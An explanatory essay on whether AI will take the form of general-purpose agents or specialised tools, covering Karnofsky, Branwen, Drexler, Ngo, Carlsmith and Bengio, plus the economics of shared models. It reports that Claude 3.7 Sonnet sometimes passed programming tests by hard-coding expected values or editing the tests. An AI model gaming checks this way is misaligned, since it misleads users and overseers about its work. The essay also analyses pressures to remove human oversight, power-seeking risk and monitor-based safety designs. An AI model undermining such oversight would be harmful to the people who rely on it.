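# The move toward general-purpose AI agents, and the economics of using one model for many tasks

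## General systems and agentic systems: what the question is

A general-purpose AI system can perform many kinds of task, such as translating, programming and answering questions about law or medicine, while a specialised system does one task or works in one domain. Systems of either kind can be tools or agents. A tool AI only supplies information or predictions that people then act on. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. For more than a decade, forecasters have disagreed about whether the most important AI systems will be many specialised tools or a few general systems that plan and act for themselves.

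Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps, now the stock example of a tool, to argue in the early 2010s that advanced AI need not be an agent. The program scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver chooses whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, quotes Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* but expects agents to outcompete tools because they will be more useful and more intelligent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler instead pictured advanced AI as a large collection of bounded services (the AI services model), with agents as one class of product among others.

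The answer affects forecasts of how fast AI will automate work. If every task needs its own tool, automation spreads task by task, because someone has to see a market for each tool, gather the data, build it and fit it into a workplace. If one model serves many tasks, a better version can improve all of them as soon as it is released. Agency matters separately, because people who use a tool must still read and act on each output, so their working hours limit the pace of automation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) suggests that more general agents could displace a wider part of the labour force, but treats this link as a hypothesis.

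Whether AI takes the form of general systems or specialised tools also affects who controls it. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers. Few companies can afford that. The frontier labs, which train the most capable models, include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If general systems became the norm, these labs would largely set the terms of everyone else's access. Thousands of companies could make specialised tools, but those tools might all run on a few labs' models, which would leave most of the control with those labs.

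Arguments about risk tend to need generality and agency together. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the worry that AI systems might seek power over people. The argument requires systems that make and carry out plans using a model of the world broad enough to represent what gaining power would bring. A Go program doesn't qualify because it plans but models only the game, and neither does a system with encyclopedic knowledge that never plans. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to above 10% in 2022. One of the six premises behind the estimate is that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, so anyone who agrees with Drexler has a reason to lower it.

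### Two scales

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) framework defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard of performance. A chatbot may make a passable attempt at thousands of tasks but match a specialist on only some of them, which makes it very general by one standard and much less so by another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the framework grades autonomy separately and does not require it for generality. *OS-MAP* (2025), a test for agents that operate computers, also uses separate axes for the breadth of tasks and how far the agent works without human help.

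Agency is harder to define. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, and the labs' definitions differ. OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", is about whether the task gets done, while Anthropic's, "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", is about who chooses the steps (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot). Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree with five parts: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. They don't include generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do count it as a component of agency, but they grade it separately, so even in their scheme a system can have a lot of one and little of the other.

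Four examples show that generality and agency can vary separately. The first, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the shape a protein folds into from its chemical sequence. It is narrow, and it is not agentic, because a biologist decides what to do with the prediction. But whether it counts as narrow depends on how finely one divides up tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this sort to other jobs, such as finding where small molecules bind to a protein.

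A Go program such as AlphaGo is at least as narrow, yet it plans. It looks ahead through possible moves and replies, picks the move that gives it the best chance of winning, plays it without anyone's approval, and starts again after the opponent's turn. Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner.

By contrast, a question-answering chatbot such as the original ChatGPT is general but not agentic. It could write a poem, explain a tax rule and correct a computer program, and after each answer it stopped and waited. It could also write a business plan if asked, but a system that writes a plan without using it to select its own actions falls outside Carlsmith's definition.

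Current computer-using models are both highly general and highly agentic. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists browsing, software engineering, science and professional work among the model's strengths, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026) describes a model that performs multi-step tasks in software through graphical interfaces. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes engineering work that runs for days, during which the model can assign parts of the job to more than a thousand subagents and coordinate their work.

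Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity, and generality.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

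The Waymo car has the highest autonomy in the table but less generality than a chatbot. Agency is therefore better described as a set of properties than as a single quantity, and "more agentic" can be ambiguous, unlike "more autonomous". The grades are two researchers' judgements of systems that are now old, and at least one grade is debatable. ChatGPT-3.5 is graded above AlphaGo for goal complexity because it responded sensibly to complicated requests, which is not obviously the same as pursuing a complicated goal.

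*How are AI agents used?* (2026) stresses that a system's autonomy depends on how people configure it. A language model can describe an investment strategy, while a similar model connected to a brokerage account, with permission to trade, is an agent that executes the strategy. Generality is mainly a property of the trained network, but agency also depends on what surrounds the network, so the same network can be much more agentic in one product than in another.

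### One method, one model or one product

The word "general" can describe a training method or a model. A general method is one training procedure that works in many domains but produces a separate model for each. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by the same procedure but used a separate network for each game. A general model is one trained network that performs many kinds of task. Carlsmith complains that the usual contrast between "AGI" and "narrow AI" conflates the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them, and confusing methods with models is one way of making that mistake.

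A product that looks like one model to its users may contain several. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router, which is software that chooses the model for each request. Smaller versions take over once a user reaches the usage limit. OpenAI said at the time that it planned to combine these models into one. Even careful sources use the name GPT-5 differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as its example of a model, as opposed to the ChatGPT system around it, while OpenAI's document uses the name for the whole system.

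Two products can also use the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the two share identical weights, the numbers a network learns in training, but have different safeguards. A system may also route questions between models for reasons other than specialisation. Fable 5.2 sends many questions on cybersecurity and biology to less capable Claude models to prevent misuse.

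Much of the evidence in this debate supports a claim about one kind of generality but is used to argue for another. AlphaZero's record is good evidence that a training procedure can carry over from one board game to the next, but not that one network can play them all. The popularity of a chatbot app shows that customers like having a single place to ask questions, whether the app uses one model or several. It is easy to make the same mistake with breadth and autonomy. Exam results in law and chemistry are evidence of breadth, but they don't show whether the system could finish a week's work alone. A driverless taxi's safety record is not evidence of breadth. Systems with subagents are difficult even to count, because a thousand subagents could be copies of one general model or a set of specialised models. The second arrangement would be much closer to Drexler's picture.

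### How developers make a model and turn it into an agent

Most current systems start as a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. In *pretraining*, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. With text, the network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce any error. To predict the next line of a contract, a recipe and a computer program, the network has to learn something about law, cooking and programming, which gives it its breadth. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private data sets, and text generated by other models as training data for its Fable and Mythos models. The result of pretraining is a foundation model, from which developers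 can make many applications.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of data for a narrower purpose, such as turning a text predictor into a helpful assistant. It can also adapt a model to a speciality. For example, a developer could train a general model on a large collection of radiological images. The result would be a specialised system built from a general one, and both sides of the disagreement could cite it in their favour.

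The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error. The model produces answers, and the procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences. In areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, the reward can be based on that check. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering. This helps with hard problems but takes more computing per request, which raises the inference cost, the cost of running a trained model.

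To turn a model into an agent, developers surround it with software called scaffolding. The software gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser, a store of notes, or control of a mouse and keyboard. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries it out and returns the result, which might be a web page, an error message or a screenshot. The model then writes its next request based on that result. The loop continues until the model marks the task as finished, or until a person or a limit in the software stops it.

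Developers now prepare models for this loop during training. *ZGCM-1* (2026) fine-tunes an open model for mathematics and search on records of agents doing research, writing software and typing commands into a terminal, including 20,217 records of multi-step research. It matches the format of the records to the tools the model will later use, and mixes in general training data throughout. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) introduces tool use earlier, in pretraining, partly by converting ordinary multi-step text into sequences of tool calls. An agent's abilities therefore depend on both the model's weights and the scaffolding around it, and a comparison of two agents may be testing either.

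### The kinds of evidence

Theoretical arguments can identify the pressures that favour agents or bounded services, but not how strong they will be. Cost reasoning can show when one model for many tasks is cheaper than several. The histories of AlphaZero and AlphaFold show how far a general method and a system built for one scientific problem, respectively, got in their own domains. Direct comparisons of general and specialised systems show which does better on a particular task, at a particular date and budget. The models that labs have released show whether product lines are merging or splitting, though product names can obscure this. Labs' statements and spending are evidence of what well-informed people with a commercial interest expect to pay off. What customers use and pay for shows which systems are worth their price to them today.

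## Arguments that agents will displace tools and collections of services

The tool-AI proposal came out of a charity evaluation. In 2012 GiveWell was considering the Singularity Institute, a small organisation whose staff expected an AI far more capable than people to relentlessly pursue a single goal, and wanted to work out which goal would be safe. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the organisation. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome from such an AI above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked its design, and suggested building tool AI instead.

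Karnofsky's alternative was a tool that would work like Google Maps but be far more capable. If programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step and have the program summarise the options for a person. Karnofsky thought they usually could, because nearly all existing software already worked this way or easily could, and concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Such a tool would lack agency but still be general, so a reply to the proposal has to show that lacking agency is a disadvantage.

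One objection is that a system may need to act to gather data. Karnofsky answered that a tool could take its data as fixed and recommend what to collect next. Once people found its recommendations reliable in some domain, they could let it act on them without review. That is a sensible way to run a project, but each skipped review makes the system slightly more of an agent, and Karnofsky gave no rule for where to stop.

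### Outcomes, speed and the person in the loop

Gwern Branwen's 2016 reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that users want the whole job done. People who ask for directions want to arrive, and an investor wants the profit and has little use for a tip that stays good for a few microseconds. A tool leaves the last part of the job to the customer, so a product that does all of it is worth more, other things being equal. Branwen allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but expects the pressure to adopt agents to remain. People also differ in how cautious they are, so some will choose agents whatever others do.

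The next step relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. Suppose a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster. The whole process then runs 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster, which can never exceed 1/*h* however fast the AI becomes. In Branwen's example, a human overseer causes half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed.

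Human review becomes more of a bottleneck as AI improves. Suppose a ten-hour job includes one hour of human review. If AI cuts the other nine hours to nine minutes, the review takes up 87% of the remaining time, and removing it would make the job almost eight times faster. A company might then accept a replacement for the reviewer that is faster but worse in most other respects.

Reviewers can also stop improving the result. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. This is good evidence that supervision can become worthless in a closed game with a clear score, but weaker evidence about running a company or a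 hospital, where supervisors also decide what counts as success.

Drexler disputes how much keeping a person in the loop slows a process, arguing that people can guide and monitor fast work without taking part in each step. A research group could let software run experiments day and night while its staff set the aims and review the results. Drexler also expects companies to have little competitive reason to hand over strategic decisions, as opposed to quick tactical ones. Amdahl's law supports this, since a process in which a board's deliberations take up 1% of the time could still be sped up as much as a hundredfold.

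Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler, doubted that this arrangement would last. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution of it. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, so it joins its narrow systems into one that makes the decisions itself, possibly with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Their disagreement depends on how long human judgement will remain useful, and neither had much evidence on that.

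The arguments from outcomes and speed support agency, but not generality. Both apply almost ideally to a trading program, which needs to know only about markets.

### Learning by acting

Branwen also claims, more ambitiously, that agents will be better than tools even at answering questions. If so, a customer who wanted only advice would still do best to get it from an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, had argued earlier that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, including what to learn, which information to keep and where to look for an answer. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion page, reprints the passage along with Karnofsky's response that the argument was vague and ignored how much ordinary software already optimises without acting. Branwen's essay provides the detail that Yudkowsky's argument lacked.

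Much of the argument concerns letting a program choose its own data. Suppose a program has to find the load at which a beam breaks, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within one part in a thousand. If someone else picks the test loads at random, it needs on the order of a thousand tests. If the program picks each load itself, it can test the middle of the range still in doubt, halve that range each time, and finish in about ten tests. Branwen cites theoretical results for simple problems in which the number of tests falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error. The savings are usually smaller on other problems. For experiments that adapt to their early results, Branwen mentions gains of 50% or more over designs that divide the effort equally.

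The essay then applies the same reasoning at every level of a system. A network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. It can choose its training examples, and a program can choose the network's design. A system can also run experiments in the outside world. For a robot arm, this may be the only practical way to learn, since random movements would include almost no successful grips. AlphaGo reached the level of a professional player by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman only after it played against itself.

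Branwen also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool, since an agent can always decline to act and just answer the question. This is true, but it doesn't establish which of the two will be easier to train, or whether the difference will be large enough to matter. Branwen concedes part of this, acknowledging that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and that the extra flexibility makes systems harder to build and can take much more computation to train.

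Much of the list also isn't about agency in any sense that would have worried Karnofsky. A network that gives some words in a sentence more weight than others chooses only in a very weak sense. The original ChatGPT did this, and it still just answered each prompt and waited for the next. A developer can also use a clever procedure to select training data and then sell a model that only predicts. These items aren't arguments for making the finished product either an agent or general-purpose. That leaves learning by trial and error in an environment, which is a strong argument for training some systems as agents. It isn't an argument for selling agents unless the resulting skill is hard to use without letting the system act.

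Language models complicate both sides of this argument. They acquired their breadth by predicting a fixed collection of text, the kind of training Branwen expected to fall behind. Yet Branwen later noted how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text. Human writing is full of people pursuing goals, and a model that predicts it well has to represent how they do so. Tool-style training went much further than the essay suggested, but it also produced models that developers could turn into agents quite easily.

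### Services in place of one agent

Drexler's services model raises the separate issue of whether anyone needs a single system with every ability. Customers want particular jobs done, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient, and none of these requires all the abilities that the others do. To meet demand for new services, developers need a good way to produce them, and AI can increasingly automate that work too. Drexler argues that a collection able to produce any service on request is as general as an AGI would be, even though no single part of it has to be general.

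Drexler's arguments for building AI this way are mostly about engineering. Developers can test specialised components separately, reuse the good ones, and use one system to check another's work for faults. A self-driving car with a conversational interface, for example, would combine separate components for vision, planning and speech. Optimising a component heavily for a bounded task also tends to remove whatever doesn't serve that task, which would leave no spare capacity for unrelated plans such as world domination. And if people can combine services to do anything they want, a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals would be harder to build and more dangerous without being more useful.

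Drexler mainly argues against that last kind of agent, which is a much narrower category than the agents Branwen has in mind. A program that repairs a company's software overnight is an agent, but in Drexler's scheme it is also a service because the job is bounded, so the spread of such programs would not refute his model. Drexler also thought that someone would probably build an AGI agent eventually unless others actively prevented it, since advanced services would make one easier to build.

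Ngo accepted that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any one system could do nearly everything. The objections are about what happens after that. It is hard to ensure that individually powerful services are safe, and hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

One of Ngo's reasons is that many tasks are hard to divide into separate services. While writing the comments on Drexler, Ngo had to keep in mind, and revise, an overall impression of Drexler's view built up from essays and conversations. It is not clear how a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays would have divided this work. Ngo objected only to modules whose roles and connections people have to specify, or at least understand, because systems that learned their own internal organisation were already outperforming hand-designed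 ones. Drexler's report held that broad ability consists of many separate tasks, each with its own inputs and outputs, and that developers would do best to build it from focused parts. That was reasonable in 2019, but pretraining on text has since supplied a single training task that covers a great many of those tasks.

Ngo also pointed out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need to understand language and reason about causes, it is more efficient to build those abilities once, and better still if the resulting system can learn new tasks without retraining. Matthew Barnett later made a similar argument in terms of cost. Of all the arguments so far, this one most directly supports a general model. It doesn't show that the model would be an agent, because a model with shared faculties could still be a tool.

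A further objection is that something has to select and combine services when a new kind of job arrives. Ngo expects this overseer to need broad knowledge of the world and to follow plans over long periods, so it would closely resemble the agent that the services were supposed to make unnecessary. Drexler could reply, as Ngo anticipates, that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. The dispute would then return to whether a system divided up in that way could compete.

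Drexler revisited the 2019 report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and judged that its abstract model still fitted the facts quite well. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened the argument that a unified system would be more complex than a collection. General agents also now looked easier to build, and people seemed likely to develop them. But Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable. Developers were adapting general models to particular jobs through fine-tuning and instructions, so generality was making specialised roles easier to fill. Drexler expected leading applications to keep using several models, even for language tasks.

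This is a large concession on generality, and Ngo's point about shared faculties looks better than Drexler's original view. Drexler conceded less on agency, at a time when most models only answered questions. He expected the most versatile services to become functionally equivalent to well-behaved general agents, but made of parts that people could inspect and control. This revised view is harder to test, because a customer who saw only the system's behavior could not tell it from the unified agent that Ngo predicted.

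### Three incentives and a modular chief executive

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith asks what would push developers towards systems that plan and have a broad understanding of the world. He uses "incentive" in a wide sense. If people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants them to be flammable.

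Carlsmith finds usefulness the most convincing incentive. Selling a product or running a scientific experiment means choosing actions for their likely effects, often in a situation too new for trial and error, and a system that can't do this will be limited. Carlsmith would take substantial comfort from learning that planning systems were not uniquely useful. The argument is mainly about agency, but it also implies some generality, because a business strategist has to know about law, markets and people.

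Available techniques might also favor agents. For tasks with little training data, the cheapest method could be to train a planner with broad knowledge and fine-tune it for each task, including tasks that need no planning. So far this has turned out about half right. Labs do start with one broad model and adapt it, but they first train it to predict text and other data, and most of the training in planning and acting comes later.

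Planning might also arise as a by-product. A developer who trains a system hard enough to do something else, such as predicting text, may end up with one that plans internally because planning helps with the task, and the developer may not notice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, makes the stronger claim that AIs tend to become more driven and agent-like as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic found sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values or changing the tests instead of solving the problem. Neither Anthropic nor its customers wanted that. The example shows that training can reward the wrong way of succeeding, but it doesn't show that training produces systems with aims of their own beyond the task.

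Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require planning, at least at the performance levels systems had reached by 2021. Factories and offices gain from specialisation, and a highly specialised system may not need as broad a view of the world. If agents are dangerous, developers may prefer to build something else.

The most useful of these cautions is Carlsmith's impression that people have a poor record when they argue that an AI will need a certain ability because humans use it for the same task. It was unclear, for example, whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft did the high-level planning one might have expected those tasks to require. Self-driving cars managed with little broad understanding of what was happening around them. Squirrels store nuts for the winter, presumably without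 thinking about it. The caution applies to Ngo, who argued from the way people reuse their faculties and from the fact that humans, the only known general intelligence, are agents. It applies equally to anyone who is sure that strategy will always need human judgement.

Carlsmith's example of a modular chief executive shows how an agent can consist of parts that are not agents. In it, a company automates its long-term planning with four systems. The first predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. The second writes plans that the first will score highly. The third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and the fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks and assigns them to other systems.

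Suppose the plan-writer proposes buying a competitor and, separately, moving production to a new factory. The predictor gives both plans high scores. The third system predicts that the judges would object to the purchase. That leaves the factory plan, and the fourth system orders the land, machinery and staff for it. None of the four systems had the goal of raising earnings. The predictor only made predictions, and the plan-writer wrote plans without acting on them, which does not count as agentic planning on Carlsmith's definition. But together, as their designers intended, they form a system that selects actions for their expected effect on earnings and carries them out.

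If the company replaces just the fourth system with a board of directors who read the best plans and decide what to do, it has something very close to Karnofsky's tool. The board is a real safeguard as long as it sometimes changes the outcome, but Carlsmith expects pressure for efficiency to push towards more complete automation as people increasingly slow the system down.

Drexler could therefore be right about how developers will build advanced AI while Branwen is right about how it will behave. Specialised components are evidence against a single general model, but they provide very little evidence about agency. The example is also neutral on generality, because the four systems could be separate networks or four fine-tuned versions of one foundation model.

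### Non-agentic by design

Some researchers accept that the pressures towards agency are strong but propose to resist them. The best-developed plan is Scientist AI, proposed by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). This system would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. Its uses would include forecasting, suggesting scientific hypotheses, and helping people develop more advanced AI more safely.

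*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. The design centres on a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish claims from facts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company announces that its product is safe. The data record that the company said so, and the Predictor estimates whether the product is safe. Similarly, the Predictor should learn that people have goals without adopting those goals.

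Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, which rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. Separate software provides any agency the wider system needs, and the Predictor checks the actions that software proposes. It estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system acts and if it doesn't, then compares the two in log-odds. The odds are the probability that the harm occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. If acting raises the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the odds increase about tenfold and the log-odds increase by about 2.3. The system doesn't act if the increase in log-odds exceeds a limit that people have set.

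Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to yield a dangerous Predictor. The Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to get a harmful plan past the check. Very few possible predictors do that, and nothing in the training favours them. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and the paper lists what the separation of claims from facts must achieve without giving a finished algorithm for it. The proof doesn't cover unintentional errors or deliberate misuse. Whether the Predictor would be good enough to compete is a separate question with its own assumptions.

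Scientist AI holds up better against the argument from speed than Karnofsky's tool. In another example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor can forecast the consequences without a person having to read anything. But the agent and the Predictor together are still an agent, much like the modular chief executive. Bengio and colleagues accept this and note that their guarantees don't stop people from using the Predictor in an agentic system. The proposal is best understood as a design for a trustworthy component. If it worked, agents might become safer, and might also become more common because customers would have less reason to fear them.

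The usual objection to relying on tools or collections of services is that competitors will build agents anyway. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) grants that great ability without agency is possible in theory, but says that economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight is a significant driver towards autonomy. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that labs are making AI agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) concludes that society has not rejected autonomous agents, though some people had hoped it would do so until someone found a credible way to make them safe.

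Karnofsky answered a version of the objection in 2012, saying that if people were going to race to build agents, the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe ones. That seems right, if incomplete. The objection shows only that choosing non-agentic AI would take coordination between companies and governments, not that such AI is impossible or a bad idea. It also depends on Branwen's earlier steps, because competitors would have much less reason to build an agent if a predictor and a few human operators could earn as much. It has no bearing on generality, since a company can gain an advantage with an agent that does only one thing.

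### What each side predicts

Some of the predictions that follow from these arguments are about agency:

- Branwen expects people to approve fewer and fewer individual actions as systems improve, starting where delay is most expensive. Drexler expects them to keep the strategic decisions, even in competitive industries, and to delegate fast tactical ones.
- If Branwen is right about learning, systems that learn by acting will beat pure predictors even at answering questions. Scientist AI can compete only if a predictor that learns from fixed data stays close behind them.
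- If Carlsmith is right about usefulness, customers will pay more for a system that finishes a job than for equally good advice about how to do it, including in complex and unfamiliar situations.

Others are about generality:

- Ngo expects developers to merge services that need the same abilities, and expects the merged systems to outperform collections whose parts and connections people designed. Drexler expects the leading products to combine several models with different jobs.
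- Ngo expects a unified system to pick up new tasks quickly, without retraining. Drexler expects developers, with more and more help from AI, to build or adapt a service for each new task.

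## Why one model for many tasks can be cheaper, and when it is not

Ngo's prediction that developers will merge services with overlapping abilities depends partly on how much money merging saves. Matthew Barnett analyzed that saving in 2023 while correcting Drexler's AI services model. Barnett understood the model to mean that developers would train a new system from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that needed the least computing. This was reasonable to expect in 2018, when training runs were small. But once a good model needs an enormous training run, starting from scratch each time looks very wasteful, because every new system would have to learn the same language and much the same facts about the world.

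### Paying for the base model once

Suppose developers want to automate *n* tasks, and a separate model for each task costs *d*. The total is *n·d*. They could instead train one foundation model at a cost of *F* and adapt it to each task at a cost of *a*, for a total of *F* + *n·a*. As long as adapting a model is cheaper than building a new one, the shared model costs less when

*n* > *F*/(*d* − *a*).

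In Barnett's illustration, each separate model costs $1,000 billion (*d*), while a shared model has a fixed cost of $999 billion (*F*) plus $1 billion per task (*a*). For one task, both approaches cost $1,000 billion. For a hundred tasks, the shared model costs $1,099 billion and separate models cost $100,000 billion, about 91 times as much.

If costs looked like this, automation would arrive suddenly. With separate models, only tasks worth more than $1,000 billion are worth automating, so companies would start with a few very valuable tasks and work slowly down the list. Once a base model exists, any task worth more than $1 billion is worth automating. If there were a hundred tasks worth $20 billion each, none would be worth building a separate model for. But together they would be worth $2,000 billion, more than the $1,099 billion cost of a shared model, so someone would build it and all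 hundred tasks would be automated. Fifty such tasks would be worth only $1,000 billion, less than the $1,049 billion cost of a shared model, so nobody would automate any of them.

The same costs limit the number of suppliers. A second company has to spend $999 billion before it can sell its first adaptation, mostly to duplicate what the first company's model already does. Barnett expected a few companies to supply base models for the whole economy, and thought that a company using a hundredth of the leader's training computation would have practically no customers.

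But Barnett gets a break-even point of one task by assuming that a single-task model costs as much as a general one. If specialised models are cheaper to build, a shared model has to handle many more tasks to justify its cost.

| Cost of each separate model (*d*) | Number of tasks at which costs are equal (*F* = $999 billion, *a* = $1 billion) |
|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | 1 |
| $100 billion | about 10 |
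| $10 billion | 111 |
| $2 billion | 999 |

Whether a general model is cheaper depends largely on how much general knowledge the task requires. Answering legal questions takes much of what a general model learns, so a developer who started from scratch would have to pay for most of it anyway. Spotting faulty welds in photographs takes very little of that knowledge. The cost of adapting a general model also varies. Barnett's examples of tasks include driving cars and stacking boxes, and a model trained mainly on text would need a great deal of new data for either.

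Barnett also acknowledged that generality comes in degrees, so it is debatable how sudden automation would be. GPT-4, for example, was more general than GPT-3. Barnett guessed that a model able to do nearly all human work would take 100,000 to 10 billion times as much training computation as one able to do a few valuable tasks. Developers would get there through a series of base models, each able to do more tasks than the last, so automation would come in several steps.

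Real base models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than $999 billion. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite one estimate that the computing alone for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and another that such spending had been roughly tripling every year.

Adaptation is much cheaper, though computing is only part of its cost. Fine-tuning a small model can take a few hours on specialised chips, but somebody has to prepare the examples. Lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 questions for the legal assistant CoCounsel, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025). Most of the adaptation cost, *a*, is therefore likely to be wages.

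A company that adapts a model with public weights doesn't have to pay *F*. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The count measures uploads, not products in use, but it shows how little it now costs to make a new model from an old one, since nobody would have pretrained that many language models from scratch.

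### Sharing the chips

One model can also be cheaper to run because its tasks can share chips. A company needs enough chips for its busiest moments, and many sit idle the rest of the time. Suppose each of a hundred tasks needs 10 chips on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5. If each task has its own model on its own chips, and the company wants capacity three standard deviations above the average, it needs 10 + 3 × 5 = 25 chips per task, or 2,500 in total.

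If one model does all the work, the chips only have to cover total demand, which averages 1,000 chips. When demand for each task is independent of the others, a surge in one often coincides with a lull in another, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of tasks. Here it is 5 × √100 = 50 chips, so capacity three standard deviations above the average is 1,000 + 3 × 50 = 1,150 chips. That is 54% fewer than before, and average use of the chips rises from 40% to 87%.

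The pool is also more reliable. If demand follows a bell curve, the pool runs short about 0.13% of the time. Each of the hundred separate systems runs short just as rarely, so at least one of them is short about an eighth of the time.

Sharing saves less when demand is correlated. Office workers in the same country start and stop work at similar hours, so many business tasks peak together. If demand for every pair of tasks has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is 5 × √(100 × (1 + 99ρ)). With ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation is 228 and the pool needs 1,684 chips. With ρ = 1, every task peaks at the same moment, so the pool needs all 2,500 chips and sharing saves nothing.

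Providers can smooth demand by serving several time zones or by delaying work that isn't urgent. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system that forecasts demand and sends non-urgent requests to chips with spare capacity. On a week of real traffic, with more than 10 million requests, the system needed 25% fewer chip-hours.

Putting all requests in one pool can also waste capacity when they vary in length. *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026) reports that 80% of requests in a data set from Microsoft's cloud fit within about 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while operators typically set up their chips for requests of 64,000 tokens or more. In the paper's example, a chip that can handle 16 requests at once with a limit of 64,000 tokens can handle 128 with a limit of 8,000. Running separate pools for short and long requests is cheaper,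 even if both use the same model.

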